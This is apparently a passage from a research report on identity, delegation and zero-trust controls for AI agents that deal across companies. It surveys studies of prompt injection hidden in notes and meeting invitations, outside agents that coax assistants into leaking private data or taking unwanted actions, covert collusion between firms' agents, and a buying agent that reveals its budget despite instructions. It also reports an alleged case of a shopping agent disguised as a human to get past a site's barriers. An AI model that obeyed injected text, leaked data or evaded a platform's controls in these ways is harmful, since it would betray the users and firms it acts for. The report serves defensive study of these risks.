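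Nguyen and Husain (2026), in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, built and attacked a system in which organisations exchange only the public keys of their certificate authorities, the services that vouch for their agents' identities. Each organisation keeps its own rules and decides on every request for data it owns. They simulated eight organisations with university-style offices (admissions, registrar, financial aid), each running five agents, and ran 14 kinds of attack with five older models, including GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-8B. With all the checks on, the share of attacks stopped rose from 43% to 84%, though they inferred some of the results behind those figures instead of measuring them. For the 11 attacks they ran at every stage, the share rose from 40% to 80%. Normal tasks succeeded about as often as before, and the checks took roughly 174 microseconds per request, which is negligible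 compared with a language model call.

So two companies can each run zero trust without a common owner, and it stops real attacks. The remaining question is whether the architecture's own scenarios cover the café chain and the roaster. Three of the scenarios Rose and colleagues describe involve outsiders.

In the scenario for contracted services, a heating technician from an outside firm visits the site. The company gives the technician's devices internet access but hides its own resources from them. This works because the technician doesn't need those resources. A roaster can't hide its ordering system from the café chain in the same way, because the chain needs that system to buy coffee.

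Collaboration across enterprises comes much closer. Enterprise A runs a project database that some employees of Enterprise B need to use. A could create special accounts for them, but Rose and colleagues warn that these soon become hard to manage. They prefer that both companies join a federated identity system, provided the enforcement points on both sides can authenticate its members. B's employees might also have to install a program on their devices or connect through a web gateway. The scenario assumes a joint project, an identity system that both sides accept, and a resource with one clear owner. The chain and its regular roaster could arrange all of that. However, the scenario covers how to protect A's database from B's employees, but not whether B should trust the data they get from it.

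Rose and colleagues claim much less for services open to the public. They write that zero trust principles do not directly apply to a page that anyone can visit without logging in. A company can set password rules for registered customers and offer them a second login factor, but not much more. Their advice on detecting attacks is also dated. They suggest that a sudden rise in requests from unknown browser types could mean an automated attack, and that the company could then limit those clients. By the autumn of 2026, such a rise could equally mean that customers had started sending agents to shop for them.

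Rose and colleagues apply their principles to work inside an organisation or with partner organisations. They exclude "anonymous public or consumer-facing business processes" because a company cannot impose its internal policies on outsiders. This limit is close to the boundary between the federated tier and open environments. A later NIST practice guide (2025) also covers partners, again as people who need to reach an enterprise's resources. Even the identity check may not be reliable when the other party is a complete stranger. Reid and colleagues observe that the cryptographic standards exist, but that there is not yet a widely trusted public service that issues and verifies agents' identities in the way Let's Encrypt does for websites.

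### What the roaster's engine is missing

Even between partners, the receiving engine has to decide with little information. Rose and colleagues want a company to monitor the condition of all its owned and associated assets and to observe all traffic on its network. They concede that when an outsider comes in through a web portal, the company can examine the device only while it is connected and may not see it between connections. If the outsider is an agent, a device scan would also miss what matters most, which is the model, the prompt and whatever the agent has just read.

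Nguyen and Husain propose a way to fill part of that gap. The caller's certificate authority writes the approved model, the tool list and a hash of the system prompt (a short fingerprint that doesn't reveal the text) into the agent's identity token. Each request then carries a signed report of what the agent is running at that moment, and the receiver compares the report with the token. The roaster could use this to detect tampering with the chain's agent without seeing the prompt, which contains the chain's top price.

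This improves on a credential alone, but it has two weaknesses. The report comes from the caller's own host, so an attacker who controls the host, or a dishonest company, can falsify it. A match also shows only that the chain is running what it approved, and it might have approved a prompt telling the agent to mislead suppliers.

The experiment also didn't test the whole design. The checks on model and prompt stopped every attack aimed at them, but Nguyen and Husain ran all eight organisations in a single process, where the monitor inspected only the first agent each request reached. The software they released does include a check by one company on another company's agent, but the attack figures don't come from that software.

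Information also goes out of date. Khan and Syed (2026), in *Agent-ZTA*, consider a user who delegates a task to agent A, which passes part of it to B, which passes part of that to C. If an attacker compromises A after the handover, B and C still hold valid credentials, and a policy engine that checks only C detects no problem. Khan and Syed separate the authority that an agent received by delegation, D, from the authority it may exercise at a given time, E(t). E(t) is always a subset of D, and it shrinks when a security alert arrives about another agent in the chain. An alert about C can likewise restrict the parts of A's and B's work that depend on C, while unrelated tasks continue.

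This is sensible inside one company, where somebody can send the alert. Khan and Syed assume a trusted decision point, a reliable record of who delegated to whom, and a supply of information about each agent's condition. Between companies, the café chain would have to warn the roaster within minutes that the chain's own agent had been compromised. At that point the chain either hasn't noticed or is still weighing the consequences of admitting it. The model refuses a request by default when information that the policy requires is missing. Probably no customer in 2026 reports on the health of its agents, so a roaster that applied this rule strictly would turn them all away.

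### When the permitted request is the harmful one

Even with better information, access control would still have an inherent limit. Rose and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker with valid credentials can reach whatever the account can reach. In 2020, they also foresaw that an attacker might trick a software agent into using privileges the attacker lacks, although they had in mind agents that administer the security system. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026), which deals with agents on supercomputers, argues that checking who is asking and in what context, as existing zero trust systems do, is necessary but not enough, because a hijacked agent still authenticates correctly.

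Nguyen and Husain's results show how large this remainder is. They hid an instruction in notes that an agent had to read, and the agents resisted it in 51% of runs with no checks and 52% with all of them. The difference came from the model: two of the five never resisted, and another resisted 93% of the time. Newer models may well do better, but that improvement would not be due to the access checks. In another attack, a single request combined a student's private data from two offices. The checks barely changed how often this attack was stopped (31% without them, 32% with them), because a legitimate task that needs both offices looks exactly the same. Nguyen and Husain only flag such requests in a log for someone to review.

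One of their successes is harder to apply to commerce than it looks. When one organisation told another to mark a student as graduated, the receiving side refused 16% of the time at first, and 71% under a new rule that organisations may read each other's records but never write to them. But an order for coffee is a request from one company that causes a write in another company's records. The roaster has to allow some of those writes, so it must again tell good orders from bad ones by their content.

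The location of the check also matters. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant summarising a week's meetings. One invitation contains a line asking it to send the user's salary details to an outside address. A check at the email service detects a valid token and an outside recipient, so it must either block all outside mail or let this message go. A guard beside the coordinating agent can trace the request to the invitation, but it cannot stop a call that bypasses it. Surapani and colleagues conclude that a system needs both, since no single position provides both a view of the workflow and control of the boundary.

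One company can build both checks and connect them. Between the café chain and the roaster, the chain, as sender, would have to build the guard with the view, while the roaster, as receiver, would build the check at the boundary. The roaster benefits from the chain's guard only if the chain has built one, and the roaster cannot tell whether it has. Surapani and colleagues describe the general problem as a chain of delegation that no organisation can assemble or verify alone.

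The same division means that no one checks the joint outcome. In the earlier example, one firm's agent read an order for 18 as bags and the other's read it as crates. Both firms' engines would have approved the order, correctly, because a known customer was placing a valid order within its limits. Neither engine could have caught the mismatch, because neither had access to both readings. A common decision point could compare them, but the firms would have to choose someone to run it, agree on its rules and send it their data. Even Nguyen and Husain's simulation used a similar arrangement, in which one monitor saw every call in all the organisations. This let them leave out the delegation tokens that they expect separately run systems to need.

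### Which parts have an owner

Most of these blind spots exist inside a single company too. An engine at the café chain cannot check whether a message between two of the chain's own agents is true. Because the chain owns all of its agents, it can make up for this by reading their logs, testing them together and shutting them down. Zero trust therefore does not need a single owner, but most of the measures that make up for its gaps do.

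| Part of the exchange | Who can enforce a rule on it |
|---|---|
| What the buying agent may send, spend and agree to | The café chain |
| Who may reach the roaster's stock data and order book, and what they may do there | The roaster |
| Which identities both gateways accept | The two firms together, if they share an identity system; otherwise each decides only whom it admits |
| The condition of the agent on the other side | Only that agent's own principal; the other firm gets a report at best |
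| Whether a message is true | Nobody; each firm can compare it with its own records |
| Whether the two firms' actions add up to the order that both intended | Nobody, unless the firms give someone the task |

The first two rows are more useful than they may seem. In the trace, the chain could have required a person to approve any change of product or any offer with a deadline. That rule would have stopped the order for 16 sacks, and the chain could have applied it without knowing anything about the roaster's agent or judging its honesty.

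## How does an agent prove to another company whom it acts for?

The roaster's gateway let in the order for 14 sacks because it came with a genuine credential. To be useful to the roaster, that credential must establish which agent sent the order, who the agent's principal is, and what the agent may commit the principal to.

The roaster can know one of these without knowing the others. Suppose a software vendor runs copies of the same buying agent for forty café chains. The roaster can be certain that it is dealing with the vendor's software but not know which chain will pay. Or it may know both the agent and the chain, but not that the chain only allows this agent to ask for quotes.

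*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro et al., 2025) proposes authenticated delegation, which should let a third party verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific person, and that this person has permitted the action. In one example, a hospital's agent sends claims to an insurer's agent. If neither can verify the other, an impostor can pose as the hospital and submit fraudulent claims. The insurer's agent may also reject genuine claims because it cannot verify who sent them, so both the hospital and the insurer need the proof.

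### What an internal identity system leaves out

Inside the café chain, an identity record works because the company that writes it also relies on it. If the record reads "purchasing agent 03, buyer, tier 2", the chain's finance system can look up what a tier 2 buyer may spend. The roaster cannot search the chain's directory, has never seen the definition of tier 2, and has no reason to believe a label that the sender could have typed itself. The roaster therefore cannot use the record to recognise the agent, hold a principal to the order, or apply a spending limit.

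A common workaround is for the agent to log in as a person. The OpenID Foundation's paper *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) warns that agents often impersonate their users in ways that outside services cannot detect, for example by operating a web browser. If a café manager gives the agent her password for the roaster's shop, the roaster's log shows the manager but not that an agent was acting for her. The roaster also can't tell what she meant to permit, since the password gives access to everything in the account, including the delivery address.

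OAuth 2.0 would have let her keep the password to herself. But *AI Identity* (2026), a review of standards and gaps, argues that OAuth assumes a person is there to consent when the program asks, and that authority passes only once, from one program to one service. Both assumptions fail when an agent reorders beans at three in the morning and hands the freight booking to a second agent. Companies that use OAuth unmodified tend to either replay the user's own token or issue broad keys that never change. Either way, they lose the accountability that OAuth was meant to provide.

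South and colleagues add that a user can limit an agent through its prompt, or the operator can block certain websites, but the service at the other end receives no information about these limits. They imagine a doctor's diagnostic agent that logs in to a telemedicine portal with basic credentials. The portal treats it as a physician and opens every record, including a video assessment that the text-only agent cannot process. The agent adds a standard caveat that it did not use all the information, but the doctor overlooks it. If the credential had listed the agent's limitations, the portal could have asked for a human review of the video.

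### One credential from issue to expiry

Suppose the chain's purchasing manager wants coffee delivered by Friday and gives the job to the buying agent. The chain's token service issues a signed credential. In the design by South and colleagues, this credential contains the agent's identity and properties, its permissions and their limits, and data about the person who delegated the task. The token in the OpenID Foundation's paper has one field for the user who granted the authority and another for the agent that uses it. King and colleagues require the same separation. They also want the agent's identifier to be traceable to an accountable operator and to stay the same when the agent's keys change, so that the roaster can recognise a regular customer's agent from month to month.

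How much the credential proves depends on how well the issuer knows the person. South and colleagues allow anything from an email account to a robust digital identity, and the signature is valid in either case.

Next, the buying agent asks a freight agent to arrange collection and passes on part of its authority. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed extension of the OpenID login standard, requires each delegation to narrow the permissions, so that nobody can pass on more than they hold. If the manager lets the buying agent order coffee and book freight for up to $5,000, the buying agent could let the freight agent book one collection for up to $400, without the right to delegate further. The roaster's warehouse has to verify every link, because a forged or widened grant anywhere in the chain invalidates the last one.

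The agent then presents the credential. A plain token works like a banknote, in that whoever holds it can use it. King and colleagues therefore require the agent to prove that it also holds a matching private key, usually by signing part of the request, so that copying the token is not enough. Authentication runs in both directions, and the roaster's side has to prove its identity before the chain's agent sends anything sensitive. As in the earlier trace, the chain's gateway then swaps the token for one that is valid at the roaster, for which an OAuth standard already exists. This works only if the roaster decided beforehand to trust the chain's issuer. (Strangers with no issuer in common have a harder problem, which comes up later.)

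The roaster's gateway now checks the signature, issuer, expiry time, revocation status and chain of delegation, and compares the permissions with what the agent is asking for. This comparison can require interpretation, because the two firms may disagree about whether "$5,000" includes freight and tax, or whether "18" means bags or crates.

The token should expire soon after the order. King and colleagues suggest that access tokens last minutes to hours, and that the credentials identifying the agent itself last hours or days. A token may be bound to one task, in which case it must not be used for unrelated ones.

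Existing standards can support the first step of this sequence, with one user, one agent and one service, but they cannot yet support longer chains in a uniform way. *AI Identity* reports that both NIST's identity project and industry baselines treat the lack of a standard format for delegation chains as a blocking gap. King and colleagues left the exact representation of chains to a later version of their draft. Two firms can agree on a private format, but the café chain would then need another format for each additional supplier.

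Telling the other side what an agent may do is sensible when a hospital deals with a records portal, but in a negotiation, a credential that permits spending "up to $20,000" reveals the buyer's limit to the seller. The chain could avoid this by first issuing a credential that lets its agent negotiate but not buy, then issuing a second for the exact price once the agents have agreed on it. King and colleagues describe a general mechanism of this kind, step-up authentication, in which a sensitive action requires fresh proof or a stronger token. It adds an exchange at the end of each deal, which seems worthwhile to keep the limit private.

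### Agent cards and payment mandates

Two protocols from Google implement parts of this. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) lets agents from different makers find and message each other. Google introduced it in April 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation that June. Each agent has an agent card, a small file that lists its name, provider, address, skills and accepted login methods. The roaster would publish a card for its selling agent, and the chain's buying agent would read it before making contact.

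Publishers have been able to sign their cards since the summer of 2025. A signature shows that the holder of a certain key published the card and that nobody has altered it since. It does not show that the agent has the skills listed on the card. The card also does not specify what the selling agent may commit the roaster to, so the buyer needs a delegation credential or a contract to establish that.

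A2A hides agents' internals from each other by design. Agents exchange messages, tasks and results, but not memory, tools or reasoning. This suits two firms bargaining over a price, but it also means that an agent's card is a self-description that the counterparty can't check against the agent's internals. A separate problem is that even a perfectly authenticated agent may mislead.

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, uses signed statements called mandates to show an agent's authority to spend. When the shopper is present, the merchant and the shopper both sign a cart mandate, which lists the goods and the price. When the shopper is away, the agent may buy under an intent mandate, which sets conditions in advance, such as the type of product, a maximum price and a deadline. The bank and the card network then receive a payment mandate, which records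 that an agent took part and whether the shopper was present.

A cart mandate would have stopped the roaster's substitution in the earlier trace, because the chain's signature would have covered 14 sacks of Colombian at $310, not 16 sacks of something similar at $305. An intent mandate for "Colombian or similar, up to $5,000" would have allowed the substitution. The more freedom a principal gives its agent in a mandate, the less the signature proves about any particular purchase, however strong the cryptography. Mandates also cover only payments, but an agent can commit its principal just as much without an immediate payment, by promising exclusivity or accepting a penalty clause.

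### When the limit changes halfway through

A credential records what the principal had decided when it was issued, and the principal may later change its mind. Suppose the chain lets its buying agent negotiate a season's supply for up to $20,000. The agent reads the limit at 10:00 and receives a token that is valid for 60 minutes. At 10:05 the finance director halves the limit to $10,000, and the chain revokes the token. The agent does not read the limit again, and at 10:40 it accepts an offer of $18,000.

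The roaster's gateway finds a valid signature and a token that expires in 20 minutes. Unless it also checks with the chain's issuer that the token hasn't been revoked, it accepts the deal, and the chain has agreed to spend $8,000 more than its finance director allows. The roaster could have kept accepting such deals for 55 minutes after the revocation.

How much status checks shorten this depends on how often the roaster makes them. Many services store the last answer and reuse it for a while. The exposure then lasts at most until the token expires or the roaster next refreshes its answer, whichever comes first.

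| Token lifetime | How the roaster checks the token's status | Longest exposure after revocation at minute 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | Not at all | 55 minutes |
| 60 minutes | Stored answer, refreshed every hour | 55 minutes |
| 60 minutes | Stored answer, refreshed every 5 minutes | 5 minutes |
| 60 minutes | New query before each acceptance | Close to none |
| 10 minutes | Not at all | 5 minutes |

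King and colleagues recommend refreshing every few minutes when the stakes are high and every hour when they are lower. With a 60-minute token, the hourly refresh may achieve nothing. They also advise services to tolerate clock differences of about five minutes, which can extend the 55 minutes to an hour.

The last row of the table is the most interesting for a company that cannot rely on its counterparties. With 10-minute tokens, the chain's own issuer renews the agent's authority six times an hour and can apply the current limit each time. The roaster only has to reject expired tokens. But the agent stops working whenever the issuer is down. King and colleagues let operators rely on expiry for routine changes but still require a way to revoke authority in emergencies.

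If the roaster sends a status query and the chain's issuer does not answer, the roaster can refuse the order and lose a sale, or accept it and check later. King and colleagues make the choice depend on the level of risk. If the roaster accepts orders without an answer, an attacker with a stolen token might be able to keep using it by disabling the service that would report the theft.

Revoking the token also doesn't change the agent's working memory. The model still has $20,000 in its instructions and will keep bargaining towards a price it can no longer pay, so the chain has to update the agent as well as the credential. The surest fix is to check authority at every sensitive action, as Reid and colleagues recommend within a single company. The chain's gateway can compare each acceptance with the current limit before sending it. This works without the roaster's help, provided the agent has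 no other way to send an acceptance.

A spending limit is harder to enforce across several orders than on a single one. Suppose the agent is negotiating with three roasters, each of which sees a valid credential for up to $10,000. If it closes all three deals at that limit, it commits the chain to $30,000, even though every roaster checked the credential correctly. Only the chain can add up the orders. According to National Law Review's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), the questions around NIST's agent work in February included how to end an agent's access in the middle of a task.

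### Stolen tokens at 700 organisations

Fifty-five minutes is short compared with the best-known theft of an agent's credentials. Companies use Salesloft's chat agent, Drift, on their websites to pick out promising sales enquiries. Each customer gave Drift OAuth tokens for its own account at Salesforce, where companies keep their customer records. In August 2025, attackers stole the tokens and used them to get into the systems of more than 700 organisations. According to Kolhe (2026), in *AI Security*, the attackers copied data from 8 to 17 August, Drift revoked its credentials on the 20th, and Cloudflare, one of the victims, heard about it on the 23rd. Google's investigators say the theft continued until at least the 18th. Cloudflare's losses included support cases, contact details and 104 API tokens, which give access to further systems.

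Once the attackers had the chat agent's tokens, they did not need to trick it. The tokens were genuine, so every organisation's check correctly identified them as valid, and no model made a mistake. The 700 victims all used the same supplier, whose security they could not inspect.

Kolhe, who leads product strategy for AI agents at the identity company Okta, concludes that what's missing is coordinated revocation, where revoking access in one trust domain takes effect at once in all the others. The dates he gives don't support this well. The attackers had about ten days because nobody acted sooner, and the copying had ended two or three days before Drift revoked anything. Revocation on the 20th would have come too late even if it had taken effect everywhere at once.

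Kolhe also wants providers to share warnings in real time, and this broader version of his proposal is stronger. If one of the 700 had noticed odd downloads on 9 August and been able to alert Drift and the rest, most of the theft might not have happened. His other main remedy, tokens that distinguish the user from the agent, would have made the logs clearer but would not have kept the attackers out.

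Narrower permissions would probably have helped most, since an agent that sorts sales enquiries has little use for a company's support cases. Each customer could have insisted on them when it first connected Drift, without waiting for a new protocol. Binding each token to a private key would have made copied tokens useless on their own, though attackers deep enough in Drift's systems might have taken the keys too.

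### Whose permission counts?

The roaster wants the chain's business and only needs to know whether the order is genuine, but some counterparties do not want to deal with the agent at all. In November 2025, Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over Comet, a browser with a built-in assistant that logs in to a user's Amazon account, looks at products and buys them. Comet had its users' authorisation but not Amazon's. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), Amazon alleged that Perplexity had disguised Comet as a human shopper to get past Amazon's barriers, while Perplexity called the suit an attempt to suppress a product that undermines Amazon's advertising.

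Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and on a similar Californian statute. On 9 March 2026 a district court ordered Comet off the site. The court followed *Facebook v. Power Ventures* and held that a user's permission could not substitute for Amazon's. The order never took effect. The Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals put it on hold a week later, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026), and overturned it on 4 August.

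The appeal depended on who had "accessed" Amazon's computers. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the assistant takes screenshots of the browser on the user's machine and sends them to Perplexity, whose servers send back instructions for the next click. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's. In *Power Ventures*, by contrast, the defendant's own systems had sent messages through Facebook. The judges concluded that the user had accessed Amazon, using Comet as a tool, and that Amazon was therefore unlikely to win its hacking claims against Perplexity.

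On 10 September the court rejected another attempt by Amazon to block Comet (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026), and the August ruling stands.

The ruling is narrow. It covers only the two hacking statutes and concerns a preliminary order, so the case continues. Cooley notes that the outcome could differ for an agent with more autonomy, or for one whose maker's servers contact the website directly. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, welcomes the result but quotes the judges' statement that they were not creating a new legal regime for agents. The judges add in a footnote that Amazon may still regulate access through its terms of service.

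Under this ruling, an agent's maker is safest when the agent works through the user's own computer and login, which is close to the impersonation that the OpenID Foundation's paper proposes replacing. An agent that ran on its maker's servers and presented its own credential would be easier to hold accountable, but its maker would be more exposed to a hacking claim. An agent on the user's machine could still identify itself, but a delegation credential proves only that the user gave permission. Such a credential would also have let Amazon recognise Comet at once and refuse it. A maker that expects its shopping agent to be refused therefore has little reason to give it a credential, unlike one that wants its agent to use an official channel such as Walmart's.

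Amazon has since changed its approach. On 20 September it began blocking Meta's agent Muse, and the next day it filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, observes that both moves rest on contract law instead of hacking law. The hacking claims may also survive, because the August ruling depended on the facts before the judges and could weaken if those facts turn out to be wrong.

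Amazon's objections to Muse match the problems a delegation credential is meant to solve. Amazon says that Meta never told it Muse would visit the store, that Muse does not identify itself while browsing, and that Muse appears to capture and store customers' login details. Meta said in its launch announcement that Muse keeps such details in secure storage and cannot see people's passwords or payment methods. Identification alone would probably not have satisfied Amazon, though. Bishop (2026), in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*, reports that Amazon had already asked Meta to remove the store from Muse altogether. Amazon maintains that agents must respect a store's decision not to take part.

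If Amazon's terms settle the matter, the customer may be the one who has broken them. Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law and comments below McCarthy's article, asks whether Amazon could bring claims against Perplexity's users now that Perplexity itself has escaped them. He sees no easy answer, because website owners need some legal power to keep out hostile traffic but will claim more than they need, and people who have to check whether they may visit each site will sometimes break a contract without knowing it. The notice that Muse's users saw on Amazon described access by an unauthorised agent as a breach of conditions "to which our customers have agreed".

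## What goes wrong when every agent is who it says it is?

If Comet had presented a perfect credential, Amazon could have checked whose agent it was dealing with and what the shopper had allowed. But even if the roaster and the café chain have such credentials and every check succeeds, the chain can still receive the wrong coffee, reveal the most it would pay or agree to a bad deal. Two roasters' agents can also still push up prices for every café in town.

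### One record, two orders

Reid and colleagues describe a misread coffee order in which the buyer's agent expects 18 bags in March and the supplier's agent schedules 18 crates for July. The delivery dates are 118 days apart because the buyer's firm writes the month first in 03-07-2026 and the supplier's writes the day first. The two firms' logs of the exchange would still match exactly.

No software raises an error, because the record is valid under both readings. A program that reads the month first would have rejected a delivery date of 18 July, because there is no eighteenth month. But 132 dates a year can be read either way, because the day and month are different numbers and both are 12 or lower. A misread quantity would not trigger this kind of error on any date.

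Reid and colleagues call the cause semantic divergence, meaning that two organisations use the same vocabulary with different meanings. Mismatched dates and units are easier to catch, because somebody eventually notices a missing delivery. A mismatch over a field labelled "authorised" is harder to catch. The buyer might use it to mean that a manager has approved the purchase, while the supplier takes it to mean that the bank has released the money. The supplier may then ship goods that nobody has paid for.

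OWASP's list of agent threats, which Reid and colleagues cite, treats such differences as something an attacker could exploit. A dishonest supplier could choose whichever reading pays better and later call it an honest mistake, and the record would fit either explanation.

The coffee order is an invented example, and Reid and colleagues give no figures for how often agents misread each other like this. A capable model with access to past orders might well query a café's sudden order for crates. But it would need some reason to question the record, and a well-formed order from a verified customer doesn't provide one.

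### Harmless answers that add up

Two agents can understand each other perfectly and still reveal too much between them. Ko and colleagues give the example of a company whose agents may share summary statistics but never an individual's salary. An outside contractor asks the payroll agent for the highest salary in the AI research department, then asks the human resources agent who the department's highest-paid person is. Both agents answer, and the contractor can combine the two answers to learn that person's salary, which neither answer reveals alone.

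The leak happens because a maximum describes exactly one person. Averages are only a little safer. If ten researchers earn $200,000 on average, and the remaining nine average $190,000 after one leaves, anyone who saw both averages can work out that the leaver earned $290,000.

Ko and colleagues explain why the usual controls miss this. Access rules can hide the salary table from outsiders, but they can still rebuild its contents from the answers to permitted questions. A filter that judges each message separately lets both answers through. If one company runs both agents, it can compare their logs. If an outside bureau runs the payroll agent, as is common with payroll, neither organisation has a record of both questions. Ko and colleagues propose a filter that reads whole conversations, but they concede that when each organisation runs its own filter, some leaks from combined answers will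 remain.

The payroll example is hypothetical, like the rest of the paper, although Nguyen and Husain's simulated attack on student records worked in a similar way. The example illustrates one of seven challenges that Ko and colleagues expect when agents work across organisations. For each challenge, they also recorded whether earlier research had provided evidence of it.

| Challenge | What could happen | Evidence in earlier work, according to Ko and colleagues |
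|---|---|---|
| Unvetted dynamic grouping | Agents form a team for one task, and a model with a hidden flaw joins it | None |
| Collusion control | Two firms' agents coordinate covertly to benefit a third party | Partial |
| Conflicting incentives and goals | A drug company's agent steers a hospital's agent towards the company's expensive products | None |
| Distributed self-tuning misalignment | Firms share training updates, and corrupted data at one firm weakens the other's agent | None |
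| Provenance obscurity | Auditors cannot trace a bad decision back through several firms' logs | None |
| Context bypass | Separate answers combine into a secret, as in the payroll example | None |
| Confidentiality and integrity | Agents process encrypted data that they cannot read, so nobody can vouch for the result | Partial |

By the paper's own account, earlier work offered no evidence for five of the seven problems and only partial evidence for the other two. The paper proposes ways to measure all seven but reports no measurements. It is best read as a research agenda, because neither a gap in the literature nor a plausible scenario shows how common a problem is. Better credentials would also help with some of these problems. In the hospital scenario, the drug company's agent impersonates a medical director. A good identity check would prevent that, but it wouldn't remove the company's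 incentive to sell its expensive drug.

### An outside agent that asks too much

A simpler kind of leak occurs when the other side asks for more than it needs and gives a plausible reason. *ConVerse* (Gomaa, Salem and Abdelnabi, 2025) measured how often this works. An assistant with access to a fictional user's emails, calendar, and medical and financial records dealt with a service provider's agent to plan a trip, buy a home or choose insurance.

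Gomaa and colleagues created 12 users and 864 attacks. In 611 of the attacks, the outside agent tried to obtain private information. In the other 253, it tried to get the assistant to act against the user's wishes, such as by adding a service or cancelling an appointment. The outside agent could use only conversation, so it could have made the same attacks with a valid credential.

In one case, a couple looking for a home have parents who visit every month. Their assistant can reasonably tell the property firm's agent that they need space for guests. The firm's agent then asks for details of the visits, supposedly to find the best layout. If the assistant says who comes, how often and from where, it leaks information that the search didn't require.

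Gomaa and colleagues tested all seven models on travel planning.

| Model | Attempts that extracted private data | Attempts that produced an unwanted action or choice | Required parts of the plan completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89% | 55% | 97% |
| Grok 3 | 68% | 43% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67% | 33% | 91% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56% | 4% | 95% |
| o3-mini | 53% | 18% | 76% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 33% | 2% | 65% |
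| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28% | 19% | 83% |

(The last column comes from the runs that tested for leaks.)

Gomaa and colleagues conclude that more capable models leak more, because a model that uses personal details to make a better plan also passes more of them on. The table only partly supports this. Gemini 2.5 Flash leaked about half as often as o3-mini and still completed more of the plan. Claude Sonnet 4 completed nearly everything and resisted almost all the manipulation. It seems possible to build an assistant that is both useful and hard to manipulate, though none of these models was good at protecting personal details while planning well.

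The success rate also depended on the kind of information. On insurance tasks, 94% of attempts on Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded when the outside agent legitimately needed a general version of the information, such as a range of asset values instead of an itemised list. When the information had nothing to do with insurance, 58% still succeeded. The models seemed to have particular trouble giving a less detailed answer than the one in the file.

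These percentages are success rates per attack, and every outside agent in the experiment was attacking, so they don't measure how often an ordinary insurer's agent would attack. The assistants also couldn't check the other side's claims. The models date from 2025, so current ones may do better. In November 2025 Gomaa and colleagues knew of no deployed system that closely resembled their set-up. Personal agents such as Muse have reached the market since, though they often deal with ordinary web pages rather than other agents.

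### When one side has the better agent

Some of what an agent gives away is its bargaining position. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models haggle over real cars, electronics and property. Each model played buyer and seller against every other model and against itself. Both agents knew the retail price. The buyer's agent also had a budget, and the seller's had an estimate of the wholesale cost. They had up to 30 rounds to agree, and Zhu and colleagues repeated each negotiation with five budgets, from below cost to well above the retail price.

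A comparison of weak and strong agents used DeepSeek-R1 as the strong model and covered 39 deals that every pairing had completed. Weak buyers paid 1% to 2% more than DeepSeek-R1 did when it bargained with itself, and weak sellers accepted prices 7% to 14% lower. A seller's whole loss comes out of profit, so a dealer who buys at $80 and normally sells at $100 loses 70% of the profit by accepting $86. The average price in these deals was about $1.4 million, so the comparison mostly reflects expensive property and may not hold for cheap goods such as coffee.

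Some agents also broke their instructions by exceeding the buyer's budget. Qwen2.5-7B, the worst, did so in about 12% of cases, while the stronger models did so in fewer than 3%. This happened only when the budget was below the retail price. A spending limit at the company's gateway would catch these breaches.

A larger budget made the buyer's agent bargain less, a problem that no spending limit would catch. The average discount was nearly nine percentage points smaller with the loosest budget than with the tightest, and some agents paid more than the retail price. In transcripts that Zhu and colleagues examined, the seller asked about the budget early on, the buyer's agent revealed it despite instructions not to do so unless necessary, and the seller then aimed for that figure.

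These were mostly models from 2024 and early 2025, bargaining over goods nobody was going to buy. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) used newer models and real belongings. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees about what they wanted to buy and sell. Agents then traded for them in the office messaging system, with a budget of $100 per employee and no human approval of any deal. In the market whose deals were honoured, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees met afterwards to swap the goods.

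Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In two of the runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then its best model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smallest. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. The median price was $12, so these differences are large. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bicycle when Opus was selling it and $38 when Haiku was. Telling an agent to negotiate aggressively had no statistically significant effect on prices.

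The employees with weaker agents did not seem to notice. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, employees rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, which could easily be chance. This matters for security because people don't report a loss they haven't noticed, and an audit log would contain only valid deals between authorised agents.

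Goods changed hands in only one of the four markets, and everyone in that market had Opus. The price gaps therefore come mainly from deals that nobody carried out, although the participants did not know this when they rated them. The participants were also volunteers from a single company, which makes both models and benefits if customers want the better one. However, Zhu and colleagues found a gap in the same direction with other models and other goods. Together, the two studies are fairly good evidence that the weaker agent tends to get the worse price, but much poorer evidence for any particular percentage.

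### Fast replies and false claims

A buyer's agent can also do badly by failing to shop around. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built at Microsoft, in which up to 100 customers' agents dealt with the agents of 300 businesses. A typical customer wanted certain Mexican dishes from a restaurant with parking, at the lowest price. The customer's agent searched, asked questions, received offers and paid.

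When the market's search returned the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result for customers. But every model favoured the first offer to arrive, choosing it 60% to 100% of the time. Bansal and colleagues estimate that this made a fast reply 10 to 30 times as valuable as a better offer.

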